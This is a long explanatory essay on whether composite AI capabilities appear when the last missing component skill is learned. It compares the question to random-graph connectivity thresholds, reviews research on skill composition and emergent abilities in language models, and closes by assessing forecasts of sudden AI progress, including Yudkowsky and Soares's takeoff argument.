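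A hitting-time theorem about skills would need a test of the whole task, separate from the tests of the skills, and a reason why nothing else could block the task once every skill is present. Difficulty in combining the skills could still block it. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares atomic tasks, which need a single step, with compound tasks, which need many steps that depend on one another. Midway through a compound task, a language model (an AI system trained to predict text) has to apply its next skill in a context that contains the results of earlier steps. If atomic tasks never produce such contexts, a perfect score on them doesn't limit the model's error rate in those contexts. The model could pass the test for every skill and still fail the compound task, just as a graph can have an edge at every vertex and still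 be disconnected.

We can test the equality only if we fix the list and the tests in advance. If we add an item such as "combining the other skills" whenever a system passes every test and still fails the task, no observation can contradict the equality.

### A toy model of independent skills

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) defines a composite capability this way in a toy model that accompanies its experiments on image generators. A system starts with none of n skills. At each time step, it learns each missing skill independently with probability p, and it never forgets a skill.

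A given skill is still missing after t steps with probability (1 − p)^t, so the system has learned it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^t. Because the skills are independent, the probability that the system has all n of them, and hence the capability, is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

For large n, this is the double-exponential law for isolated vertices. Let λ = −ln(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small, and let t = (ln n + c)/λ. Then (1 − p)^t equals e^(−c)/n, so P equals (1 − e^(−c)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−e^(−c)). In the random graph process, each new edge near the threshold reaches a given isolated vertex with probability about 2/n. Setting λ = 2/n gives t = (n/2)(ln n + c), the formula for the time when the last isolated vertex disappears.

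The toy model therefore reproduces the calculation of when the last local obstacle disappears, but not the proof that the global property appears at the same moment.

Solving for t gives the time at which the capability has arrived with any chosen probability. The table uses p = 0.01.

| Number of skills | 5% probability | 50% | 95% | Steps from 5% to 95% | Ratio of 95% time to 5% time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
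| 1 | step 5 | step 69 | step 298 | 293 | 58 |
| 10 | step 134 | step 269 | step 525 | 390 | 3.9 |
| 100 | step 351 | step 495 | step 754 | 403 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | step 1,265 | step 1,411 | step 1,670 | 405 | 1.3 |

Okawa and colleagues describe the curves as much sharper when a capability needs more skills, but this is true only relative to when the rise happens. Measured in steps, the rise takes longer with 100 skills than with one. On a logarithmic time axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the curve for 100 skills looks far steeper than the curve for one. Multiplying the number of skills by ten delays the rise by only about 229 steps.

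With 100 skills, the system has learned an average of 90 by step 229. Half of all runs still lack the capability at step 495, when the average number of missing skills is 0.7. Once only one skill is missing, learning it takes another 100 steps on average. An observer who counted skills would see steady progress long before the capability appeared.

The law also depends on the skills being similar and independent. In the standard graph process every vertex has the same chance of gaining an edge, but skills may not all be equally easy to learn. If the system learns one of the 100 skills ten times more slowly than the rest, with p = 0.001, the median time rises from 495 steps to about 750. The climb from 5 to 95 per cent then takes about 2,600 steps, so having many skills no longer makes the rise relatively sharp. If instead the system learns all 100 skills together because they have a common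 cause, the median falls to 69 steps, as for a single skill. If it can start on each skill only after learning the one before, the average time is 10,000 steps and the distribution is close to a bell curve.

### Three rules for combining skills

The toy model treats each skill as either present or absent. In practice, a system usually has some success rate at each skill, and these rates could determine its performance on the whole task in several ways.

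Under an all-or-nothing rule, the capability counts as present when every skill reaches a pass mark, such as 80 per cent. The last skill to reach the mark is the last obstacle, as in the toy model.

Under a weakest-skill rule, performance on the whole task equals performance on the worst skill. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Law of the Weakest Link*, trace the idea to Liebig in 1840 and compare it to a barrel that holds no more than its shortest stave allows. If the whole task has the same pass mark as the skills, it passes exactly when the last skill does, so this rule also has a single last obstacle. But the score for the whole task doesn't have to jump, because it rises only as fast as the score for the weakest skill.

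Zhong and colleagues scored 17 AI models from 2024 on single skills and on tasks that combined two of them. In 58 cases the model was clearly better at one of the two skills than at the other. The combined score was below both single scores in 38 of these cases, and in the other 20 it was between them but closer to the lower one. Claude 3 Opus, for example, scored 66 for reasoning and 62 for image recognition, but 54 on tasks that needed both. Taken at face value, these results mean that the weakest-skill rule predicts combined scores that are slightly too high.

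Some of the shortfall may come from harder questions, since most of the combined tasks had their own question sets. The Spanish reasoning questions, however, were direct translations of the English ones. On these, all seven Claude and Gemini models scored within about two points of their English scores, which fits the weakest-skill rule well. The three Llama models lost between three and eight points.

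Zhong and colleagues also changed the models' standing instructions to improve one skill at a time. For Claude 3 Haiku, one set of instructions raised image recognition, the weaker skill, by 3.7 points and lowered reasoning by 1.4, and the combined score rose by 4.6. Another set raised reasoning by 2.9 points and lowered image recognition by 1.0, and the combined score fell by 3.5.

When a task has many steps that must all succeed, and the steps fail independently, the success rate for the whole task is the product of the success rates of its steps. A task with 50 steps succeeds 0.52 per cent of the time if each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of the time if each succeeds 99 per cent of the time. No step is the last obstacle in the 90 per cent case, because making one step perfect raises the overall rate only to 0.57 per cent.

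The rules can give completely different results for the same system, as these examples with 50 skills show. For the product rule, each skill is one step of the task.

| Success rates of the 50 skills | All-or-nothing, pass mark 80% | Weakest skill | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90% | present | 90% | 0.5% |
| All at 99% | present | 99% | 60% |
| 49 at 99%, one at 50% | absent | 50% | 31% |
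| 49 at 99%, one at 0% | absent | 0% | 0% |

The last row is the only one where a single missing skill blocks the task under all three rules. When every success rate is either 0 or 100 per cent, the rules are identical.

The product rule can also produce exactly the same curve as the toy model. If training smoothly reduces the failure rate of every step, so that it equals (1 − p)^t at time t, the success rate for the whole task is (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. In the toy model, this formula gives the share of training runs that have gained the capability, and each run jumps when it gains its last skill. Under the product rule, the same formula gives the success rate of a single system that improves gradually and has no last skill. We therefore cannot tell from the shape of the curve whether there was a last missing skill.

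Okawa and colleagues write that the toy model's curves look "strikingly similar" to those from their experiments. But they use a product rule to measure accuracy in the experiments, multiplying the probabilities that an image has the right shape, colour and size. The resemblance is therefore only weak evidence for a last missing skill.

### Skills and texts as a random graph

Other theories represent skills as vertices of an actual random graph. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) link each piece of text to k skills, drawn at random from a large set, that a reader needs to understand it. A model's competence at a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly about texts that require that skill. Its competence at a group of skills is the share it answers correctly about texts that require all of them.

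Nobody knows which texts the model will get wrong. But because the links are random, no small set of texts can include an unusually large share of the texts for very many skills. Arora and Goyal use this to derive guarantees of the form "at least 80 per cent of skills have a success rate of at least 84 per cent", which hold whichever texts the model gets wrong.

Arora and Goyal extend the guarantees to pairs of skills by joining texts two at a time. A double text needs twice as many skills, which they regroup as k random pairs, and it is about twice as likely to contain a mistake. Halving the model's error rate therefore gives the same guarantee for pairs that held for single skills before. If a tenfold increase in scale halves the error rate, as they assume for simplicity, the guarantee for single skills extends to pairs after a tenfold increase and to groups of four after a hundredfold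 increase.

With 10,000 skills there are about 400 trillion groups of four, so most of them cannot have appeared in training. But in this theory competence is always a fraction that improves gradually, so there is no last missing skill and no sudden transition. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence".

In *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, Liao, Chang and Hong (2024) keep the links between skills and texts but add a learning process. Their learner understands a text only if it has every skill in the text, and it can learn a new skill from a text only if it already has all the others in that text. At first, it can learn only from texts with a single skill. Each skill it learns then makes other texts useful, much as some error-correcting codes recover missing symbols one after another.

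With an average of three skills per text, this process has an abrupt threshold at about 1.04 training texts per skill. Suppose there are 20,000 skills. According to the equations of Liao and colleagues, a learner with 20,000 texts stalls after learning about a third of the skills, while one with 22,000 texts learns about 93 per cent. If the learner could pick up two new skills from one text, the threshold with five skills per text would fall from about 2.5 texts per skill to about 0.6.

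This jump is real, but learning the last missing skill does not cause it. Just above the threshold, the learner still lacks about 1,400 of the 20,000 skills and fails to understand about 18 per cent of new texts. Some skills appear in no training text, which sets a minimum error rate. Covering every skill at least once is the coupon collector's problem again and takes about 66,000 texts.

### A giant component is not a connected graph

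Liao and colleagues also ask when the learned skills become linked. They link two learned skills if both appear in the same training text, and look for a giant component, a connected piece that contains a positive fraction of all the skills. This component forms when c²Rζ exceeds 1, where c is the average number of skills per text, R the number of texts per skill and ζ the share of skills learned. With five skills per text, it appears at about the same point as the jump in learning. With one skill per text, learning improves gradually, and the giant component appears only at about 1.5 texts per skill.

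*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) uses the giant component to explain sudden capabilities. Its model learns concepts from texts and skills from concepts. Skills come in levels, and acquiring a skill requires all its prerequisites at the level below, so this part of the theory follows the all-or-nothing rule. Two skills at the same level become linked when they have occurred together often enough in training and the model has the prerequisites of both.

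Nayak and Varshney then assume that a model that can combine skill A with B and B with C can also combine A with C. The model can therefore do a task that needs m skills if paths of links join them all. They treat the links as random, so the skills at one level form an Erdős–Rényi random graph, and the giant component appears when each skill has one link on average. If the giant component contains a fraction γ of the skills, the model succeeds at the task with probability at least about γ^m.

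The analysis of connectivity used the same kind of measure, the probability that all vertices in a random sample lie in one component. For 1,000 skills, this kind of measure gives the following figures.

| Average links per skill | Skills in the giant component | Success if the task needs 5 skills | 50 skills | All 1,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
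| 2 | 80% | 32% | 0.001% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 94% | 74% | 5% | practically 0 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 97% | 70% | 0.1% |
| 6.9 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 37% |

The giant component starts to form at about 500 links, but the graph typically becomes connected only at around 3,500. No particular skill has to join for a giant component to form, and its share of the skills grows continuously from zero. A task that needs five skills becomes likely to succeed while dozens of other skills are still unlinked. Only a task that needs nearly all the skills remains unlikely to succeed until the last isolated ones are linked.

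The connectivity theorem would apply directly to a task that needs all 1,000 skills if the links arrived in uniformly random order and the ability to combine skills carried over along paths. The model would then almost certainly become able to do the task at the moment the last isolated skill gained its first link to another skill, which can be long after the model learned the skill itself.

Nayak and Varshney also explain why measured progress can be smooth or uneven. On a task that draws on skills at a single level, accuracy has one steep rise. If a task mixes questions from many levels, the average of many steep rises can look gradual. If the levels fall into separate clusters, accuracy rises, plateaus and rises again.

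Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, apply the same idea to knowledge of which properties go with which entities. Their graph has entities, such as "man" or "lawyer", on one side and properties, such as "tall", on the other. An edge joins an entity to a property when the training data contain the pair. If a path joins an entity to a property, the model can in principle infer that they go together, even if it has never seen the pair.

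With |E| entities and |K| properties, a giant component forms after about √(|E||K|) random entity-property pairs. In the main experiment by Lubana and colleagues, each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so this takes about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs. It typically takes about 13,000 pairs, more than 30 times as many, before every property has at least one entity. Lubana and colleagues propose that the model starts to generalise when the giant component forms, while most properties still have no entity.

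In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) keep the giant component of the 2024 theory and extend the theory to the computation a model performs when it answers a question. They describe reasoning as a random search through the graph of learned skills and calculate the chance of success for different search strategies. In this theory, a capability can appear because the model reasons for longer, even when making the model larger no longer helps. Knowing when the model learned the last missing skill would then not be enough to determine when the capability appears, because that would also depend on how long the model is allowed to search.

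*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states the giant-component account this way: a capability appears if and only if the graph of learned regularities gains a giant usable component. This equivalence is part of the model's definition, as is the rule that a capability consists of all its skills. The two definitions predict different dates for the capability's appearance because a giant component can form while many regularities are still missing.

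## Testing the analogy: measuring the skills and the whole task together

If a composite capability arrives with its last missing skill, then the dates at which a model acquires the skills should predict the date of the capability. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, called checkpoints, and researchers can use them to find these dates. A fair test has five steps:

1. List the component skills before looking at any results.
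2. Measure each skill alone at every checkpoint, with a pass mark fixed in advance.
3. Find the checkpoint at which the last skill passes.
4. Find the checkpoint at which the whole task passes. The time between the two is the lag.
5. Measure the whole task again with a graded score, such as the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

The analogy predicts a lag of zero in nearly every training run. A positive lag means something else blocked the task after the last skill arrived. A negative lag means the model did not need one of the listed skills, or the test for that skill was harder than what the task required. The graded score shows whether the model changed suddenly. It may not have, just as the edge that finally connects a random graph hardly changes the share of connected pairs.

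### Coloured shapes

Okawa and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023 on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small, which makes eight combinations. They trained the model on only four: the large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one feature. After each pass through the training data, called an epoch, they had the model generate 50 images of a requested object and used simple classifiers to identify the shape, colour and size in each image.

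Shapes and sizes were roughly right by epoch 4, but most objects stayed red until about epoch 10. At about epoch 20, the model learned to use blue for untrained objects that differ from some training example in one feature. The small blue triangle differs from every training example in at least two features, and the model could not draw it until about epoch 40. The model learned in the same order when background colour was added as a fourth feature.

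Colour was the last feature the model got right for the small blue triangle, and the combined score rose at the same time. This lag of zero follows from how Okawa and colleagues measured the skills. They scored all three features on images of the small blue triangle itself, and the combined score is a product, so it had to rise with colour once shape and size were right. The model could already turn other untrained objects blue at about epoch 20. If we date the colour skill by those objects, the lag is about 20 epochs.

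The experiment also scored the same images in two ways. A score that multiplied the three features rose suddenly, while one that added them rose smoothly. A check on photographs of faces, sorted by gender, smile and hair colour, only partly reproduced the order of learning. The model got one untrained combination correct before it had learned the combinations in its training data.

### Dates for 91 language tasks

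*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the full test. Liu and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks, such as translating a word or capitalising it, and 38 composite tasks, most of which chain simple ones, such as translating a word and then capitalising it. They therefore knew the components in advance. They tested language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using about 20 checkpoints of each model. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy exceeded a fixed threshold, usually 80 per cent.

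In 54 of the 76 cases checked, the composite task came no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it came before one component, and in three it came before both. For graphs, the corresponding inequality holds in every run, but here it failed in 29 per cent of cases. The tests may partly explain these failures. All three cases in which the composite came before both components involve finding a first letter. The example given for that skill uses a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", whereas the composite tasks need only the first letter of a single word.

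The order of learning was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. But the average was only 0.50 when Liu and colleagues set the pass mark at 80 per cent of each model's own best score, which a weak model can reach without being able to do the task.

This experiment tested the order of learning, not the length of the lag. But another result suggests that composite tasks have their own timing. Liu and colleagues predicted each composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks that the model represents similarly internally. When they used only simple tasks, the error rose in every model, by an average of 13.5 percentage points. The curves of the other composite tasks evidently contained information that those of the simple tasks lacked.

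### What changes inside a model when a skill arrives

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the missing component inside the model. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. The runs differ in their random seed, which sets the model's starting values. Each run has 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart.

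Each test was a single prompt, and a model passed if it assigned the highest probability to the correct next token (a word or part of one). In the copying test, the prompt gave a string and then repeated all of it except the last token. Models of the same size learned to supply that token at very different times, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten runs at 160 million and 410 million parameters succeeded. In the run that Baherwani and colleagues examined closely, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints.

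The leap coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens it draws on at each position. Before the leap, two important heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to copy. Baherwani and colleagues imposed the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the leap on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint already had nearly everything else the task needed.

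This is good causal evidence for a last missing component, but it doesn't establish a lag of zero. Baherwani and colleagues found the leap first and then chose the heads that did most to reproduce it. Copying needs both attention patterns, and both appeared between the same two checkpoints, so we cannot tell which came last or how soon success followed.

Baherwani and colleagues also used an artificial task for which they knew the correct attention pattern in advance. A small model had to compute 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of 16 input bits. The model's error dropped each time it learned which inputs determined one of the outputs, and the order in which it learned them varied with the random seed. When the researchers steered the model's attention towards the right inputs from the start, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once. The model completes the whole task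 when it learns the last output, but only because the task consists of those 16 outputs. The researchers leave open whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities in the same way.

### Training the same model many times

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, had already shown that a model's success can depend heavily on its random seed. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model per size would also see a jump, but the size at which it appeared would depend partly on chance.

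Models with fewer than three layers never managed the longer sums, but most runs succeeded only at a size well above this minimum.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mix, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, some copies still scored near zero, while the rest scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, every copy scored about 25 per cent or more. Formatting is therefore a component skill without which a model scores near zero, but learning it raises a model that lacks the relevant knowledge only to the level of guessing.

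These results resemble the random graph process, where each run becomes connected when a single edge is added, although the share of connected runs rises smoothly. However, Zhao and colleagues compared finished models that differed in size and training data, so they did not measure when any skill appeared during a run. Their results do show that researchers should calculate the lag between the last skill and the capability separately for each run, because averaging over seeds first would smooth out both arrivals.

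### Knowing both facts and missing the answer

A language model may correctly answer who wrote a certain book and, separately, when that author was born, yet give the wrong answer when asked for the birth year of the book's author. In 2022, Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often failed in this way, and called the shortfall the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in later models by counting how often a model failed the combined question when it had answered both parts correctly.

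| Model | Combined questions failed, with both parts known |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 31% |

Missing knowledge cannot explain these failures, because the count excludes every question with a part the model didn't know. The figures come from finished models, so they don't show how long the lag lasts, but they do show that it had not ended for many questions. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, had smaller gaps than comparable models that answer directly.

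Some later models combine facts better even without written reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that, on questions built from facts the models already know, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent correctly when it had to link two facts and 34 per cent when it had to link three. Linking three facts takes two joins. If each join succeeded independently 60 per cent of the time, both would succeed 36 per cent of the time, which is close to the observed 34. Claude Opus 4 scored 31 per cent on two facts, so the same calculation gives 10 per cent on three, and it actually scored 7. Joining two facts thus behaves roughly like an extra step with its own success rate.

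That success rate also depends on how the model learned the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught models invented facts through further training, so they could not have memorised the answers. The models could not combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. A model may therefore be able to state a fact without being able to use it as a component.

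A model can also skip a component, so a logically complete list of skills may not match the steps the model takes. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer in the internal states of a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters. When the model turned a word into its opposite and then into Spanish, the opposite appeared clearly in those states. When it went from a film to the director's birth year, they found no trace of the director, even though the answers were correct.

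### Teaching a model to combine what it knows

Many of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Researchers can first teach the component skills and then choose whether later training includes combinations of them.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model functions that transform strings of text. Reinforcement learning on chained functions then enabled the model to apply pairs it had never seen together, as well as longer chains. Training it to predict the next token of the same data did not produce this ability. In a blog post on the work, Yuan and colleagues say that with reinforcement learning on single functions only, the model excelled at those functions but failed to combine them. The lag can therefore last as long as the training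 contains no combinations.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* compares the two kinds of training on data structures such as lists and trees. Some models practised single operations, and others practised sequences of operations for the same number of training steps. In the hardest tasks, a model had to work along several branches and then merge the results. All the models performed the single operations in these tasks almost perfectly. As the tasks grew longer, the model trained only on single operations soon fell almost to zero accuracy. The model trained on sequences did much better, though its accuracy also declined sharply with length.

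The easier tasks isolate two other difficulties. Repeating one operation many times is hard because an early error spoils everything after it. Alternating between insertion and deletion also requires the model to switch skills, and practice on single operations helped little or not at all with these mixed sequences.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if it has no prior ability to do so. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve separate algebra problems and then practised chains of three to five of them through reinforcement learning. This improved its results on these chains if its earlier training had included chains of two, but not if it had seen no chains, even though it had the separate skills. *Select and Improve* notes the tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues.

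The component skills still matter. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) studies questions that combine memorised facts with new facts in the prompt. Models trained directly on these combined questions scored 90 per cent, while a model that had learned to use each kind of fact separately scored far lower. Reinforcement learning then taught models to answer combined questions in general, but only if they already had both separate skills.

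The lag also depends on how the skills fit together. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on separate mathematical skills above 69 per cent, but the models nearly always failed problems that combined two of them. In programming, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that success on unseen combinations rose from near zero to 60–70 per cent. It attributes the difference to the fact that a program can join existing modules, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new strategy.

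When a model masters a task can depend on how the operations are arranged, as well as on which operations the task requires. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models mastered calculations that divide the work evenly before long, lopsided ones, even when both used the same operations.

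In these experiments, composition is a further obstacle, much as two leaves with a shared neighbour are a further obstacle to a perfect matching. We can add it to the list of skills without making the analogy true by definition, as long as we test it separately. Yuan and colleagues' model learned to chain functions in one task and could then do so in another, where it had practised only the single steps. We could therefore measure chaining in the first task as a separate skill and use it to predict success in the second.

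### Jumps in the score and jumps in the model

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that appeared suddenly in larger language models. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they called an ability emergent if performance stayed at chance up to a certain scale and then rose well above it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

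*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the mechanism as a graded score cut off at a pass mark. Suppose a model's scores on different questions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and an answer needs 70 points to pass. As the average score rises steadily from 60 to 80, the pass rate rises from 2 to 98 per cent, mostly between averages of 65 and 75. Requiring every token of an answer to be correct has a similar effect, through the product rule. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with graded measures, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

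They accepted that some jumps could be real discontinuities, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). Zhao and colleagues cite their estimate that 8 per cent of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, remained emergent.

Several replies look for jumps in graded measures:

- Du and colleagues, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts, found that some abilities appear once a model's general prediction error falls below a certain level, whether or not the measure is graded.
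- Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models' knowledge of the biographies still changed sharply when measured by prediction error.
- Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score for addition with the largest error on any single token. The successful and failed runs still formed two groups.
- Baherwani and colleagues saw the leap in the probability of the correct token.

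The last result is weaker evidence of an abrupt change than it looks, because a probability can rise sharply while the logarithm of the odds rises steadily. For example, as that logarithm goes from −6 to 6 at a constant rate, the probability goes from 0.2 to 99.8 per cent, and three-quarters of the increase falls in the middle third. A leap between consecutive checkpoints still requires a large change in the odds, but to call that change abrupt we need to know how fast the odds were changing before. The two groups found by Zhao and colleagues are stronger evidence, since they persist when the measure is a logarithmic error.

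*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* summarises the argument by Krakauer and colleagues that no accuracy curve can settle the matter unless an internal mechanism has been identified. A smooth graded score is compatible with the hitting-time analogy, because connectivity, like success on the whole task, is pass-or-fail. Such a score does rule out the stronger claim that the model itself changes greatly when the last skill arrives.

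### How the test can go wrong

Choosing the component after seeing the results is the easiest way to find a false coincidence. Suppose 53 candidate skills each pass independently at a random checkpoint out of 20, with every checkpoint equally likely. The chance that at least one passes at the same checkpoint as an unrelated task is 1 − (19/20)^53, or about 93 per cent. A researcher could then present that skill as the missing one. Liu and colleagues make a related criticism of "quanta", the discrete units of skill proposed by Michaud and colleagues. They argue that researchers have to discover quanta afterwards, and that quanta often do not correspond to anything interpretable.

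Leaving out a skill causes the opposite error, because a model that learns that skill late seems to have trouble combining the others. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Gandhi and colleagues in which models that lacked habits such as checking an answer, backtracking and setting intermediate goals gained less from the same reinforcement learning. These habits rarely appear on lists of the skills a mathematics problem needs.

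Correlated skills are harder to handle. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of 29 models and 27 tasks in which three underlying factors explained the differences in performance. If most skills improve together, several may pass at the same checkpoint as the whole task, and small measurement errors then determine which one counts as last. Models that lack exactly one skill will also be rare. Researchers can create such models by withholding the training data for one skill, but they must check that the model has learned the others separately. In one of Okawa and colleagues' experiments, the only small object in the training data was a blue triangle. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles, because nothing in its training had separated size from shape.

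Widely spaced checkpoints can miss a lag. If the lag is L and the checkpoints are D apart, with D greater than L, the two events fall in the same gap with probability 1 − L/D. Liu and colleagues describe their checkpoints as roughly 20 billion tokens apart, so a lag of 5 billion tokens would appear as zero about 75 per cent of the time. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, which is close enough to detect that lag but could still miss one of a few hundred million. A developer who has kept the training data can resume from the checkpoint before the jump and save checkpoints more often.

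Short tests add another source of error, and several of Liu and colleagues' simple tasks have only 20 questions. A model with a true accuracy of 70 per cent will score above 80 per cent on 20 questions about one time in nine. Because the date of a skill is the first checkpoint where the model scores above the pass mark, each extra checkpoint gives it another chance to pass early by luck. In one of their checks, Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring the model to stay above the mark for three checkpoints in a row.

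## Judging forecasts that AI will jump when its last missing skill arrives

Some forecasters claim that one missing skill is holding back an otherwise ready AI system, and that the system will achieve far more once developers supply it. The second claim does not follow from the first. In the random graph process, the last isolated vertex is usually all that keeps the graph from being connected, yet joining it to the rest hardly changes the share of pairs of vertices linked by a path.

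### A small gear with a large effect

*Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, sets out the simplest form of the argument. A machine that lacks one gear may do nothing until a simple part is added, so a jump doesn't require a great discovery just beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI progress could be sudden, remarks there that removing "a few simple gears that are 2% of a machine's mass" can reduce its performance by far more than 2 per cent. In one version of the argument, an AI with an IQ of 30 is useless for AI research, while one with an IQ of 35 can automate some part of it. The first project to reach that level then outgrows all the others.

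Much of the support for these forecasts comes from biology. Wei Dai reasons that John von Neumann's brain must have had nearly the same architecture as an ordinary professor's, so a few design changes might improve an AI by as much as the gap between the two. But Yudkowsky points out that evolution cannot literally have added a missing gear to a brain that didn't work without it, because every ancestor had to function. Comparisons between brains therefore suggest that small changes can have large effects, but they are not examples of a nearly complete machine that can do little until it gets its last part. AI developers could build such a machine, because a model trained on human writing may learn skills that people developed with the help of a good long-term memory, and still lack that memory.

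AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a survey of arguments about artificial general intelligence, calls this kind of jump a payoff threshold. For example, a boat that improves steadily may suddenly be good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that people put more effort into reaching a threshold when the payoff is larger. If a gun that fires at just over 500 metres per second is worth a hundred times as much as one that fires at just under, manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The speed of guns may then jump even if their value for money doesn't.

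This reply assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is, a difficulty that *Missing gear for intelligence* raises in a note. Developers can see that models have poor long-term memory, and they are working on it, but they can't fund work on a gap that nobody has identified.

### The last piece of a mixture

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in effect apply the all-or-nothing rule to intelligence as a whole in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that human intelligence may have depended on a mixture of factors, each of which had to be good enough. An AI could then lag behind early humans in something like long-term memory and still improve sharply "once the last piece clicks into place". They add that, for all we know, any of a dozen factors could be the missing piece.

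Forecasters also compare AI progress to nuclear fission, where the threshold is an average of one new neutron per neutron. At 0.99, a chain started by one neutron dies out after about 100 neutrons on average, while at 1.01 it can grow without limit. As with the giant component of a random graph, nothing in particular is missing just below the threshold. AI progress could therefore accelerate suddenly without a last skill arriving, if AI systems begin to improve their successors in a runaway process.

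Yudkowsky and Soares think AI will probably cross some threshold of this general kind. Their main conclusion, that superintelligence would kill everyone, does not depend on it.

How much a missing piece matters depends on whether something else can do its job. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the skills have levels x₁, …, xₙ, a standard formula for output is

(average of xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

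When σ is close to 0, strong skills can't make up for a weak one, and output equals the level of the weakest skill. As σ grows, strong skills make up for weak ones more easily. Suppose nine of ten skills are at 100 per cent and the tenth is at 1 per cent.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with the weak skill | Gain from perfecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1% | 100-fold |
| 0.5 | 9% | 11-fold |
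| 1 | 63% | 1.6-fold |
| 2 | 83% | 1.2-fold |

A forecast of a large jump therefore needs a skill that is both very weak and hard to replace. Ethan Mollick gives an example of partial replacement in *The Shape of AI*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing. AI image generators used to be too poor to draw presentation slides, so Claude and ChatGPT made slides by writing code. The results were usable but a little dull. Then Google's Nano Banana Pro became good enough to draw each slide as a picture, and the slides improved greatly. The improvement was abrupt, but AI could already make usable slides because coding had substituted for drawing.

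### People fill the gaps

AI Impacts describes another version of the argument under the heading "uneven skills". To replace a person at some task, a system must reach a minimum level in every ability the task requires. By the time it does, it will be far better than people at most of those abilities. A self-driving car that is safe in all conditions might be much better than a human at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common.

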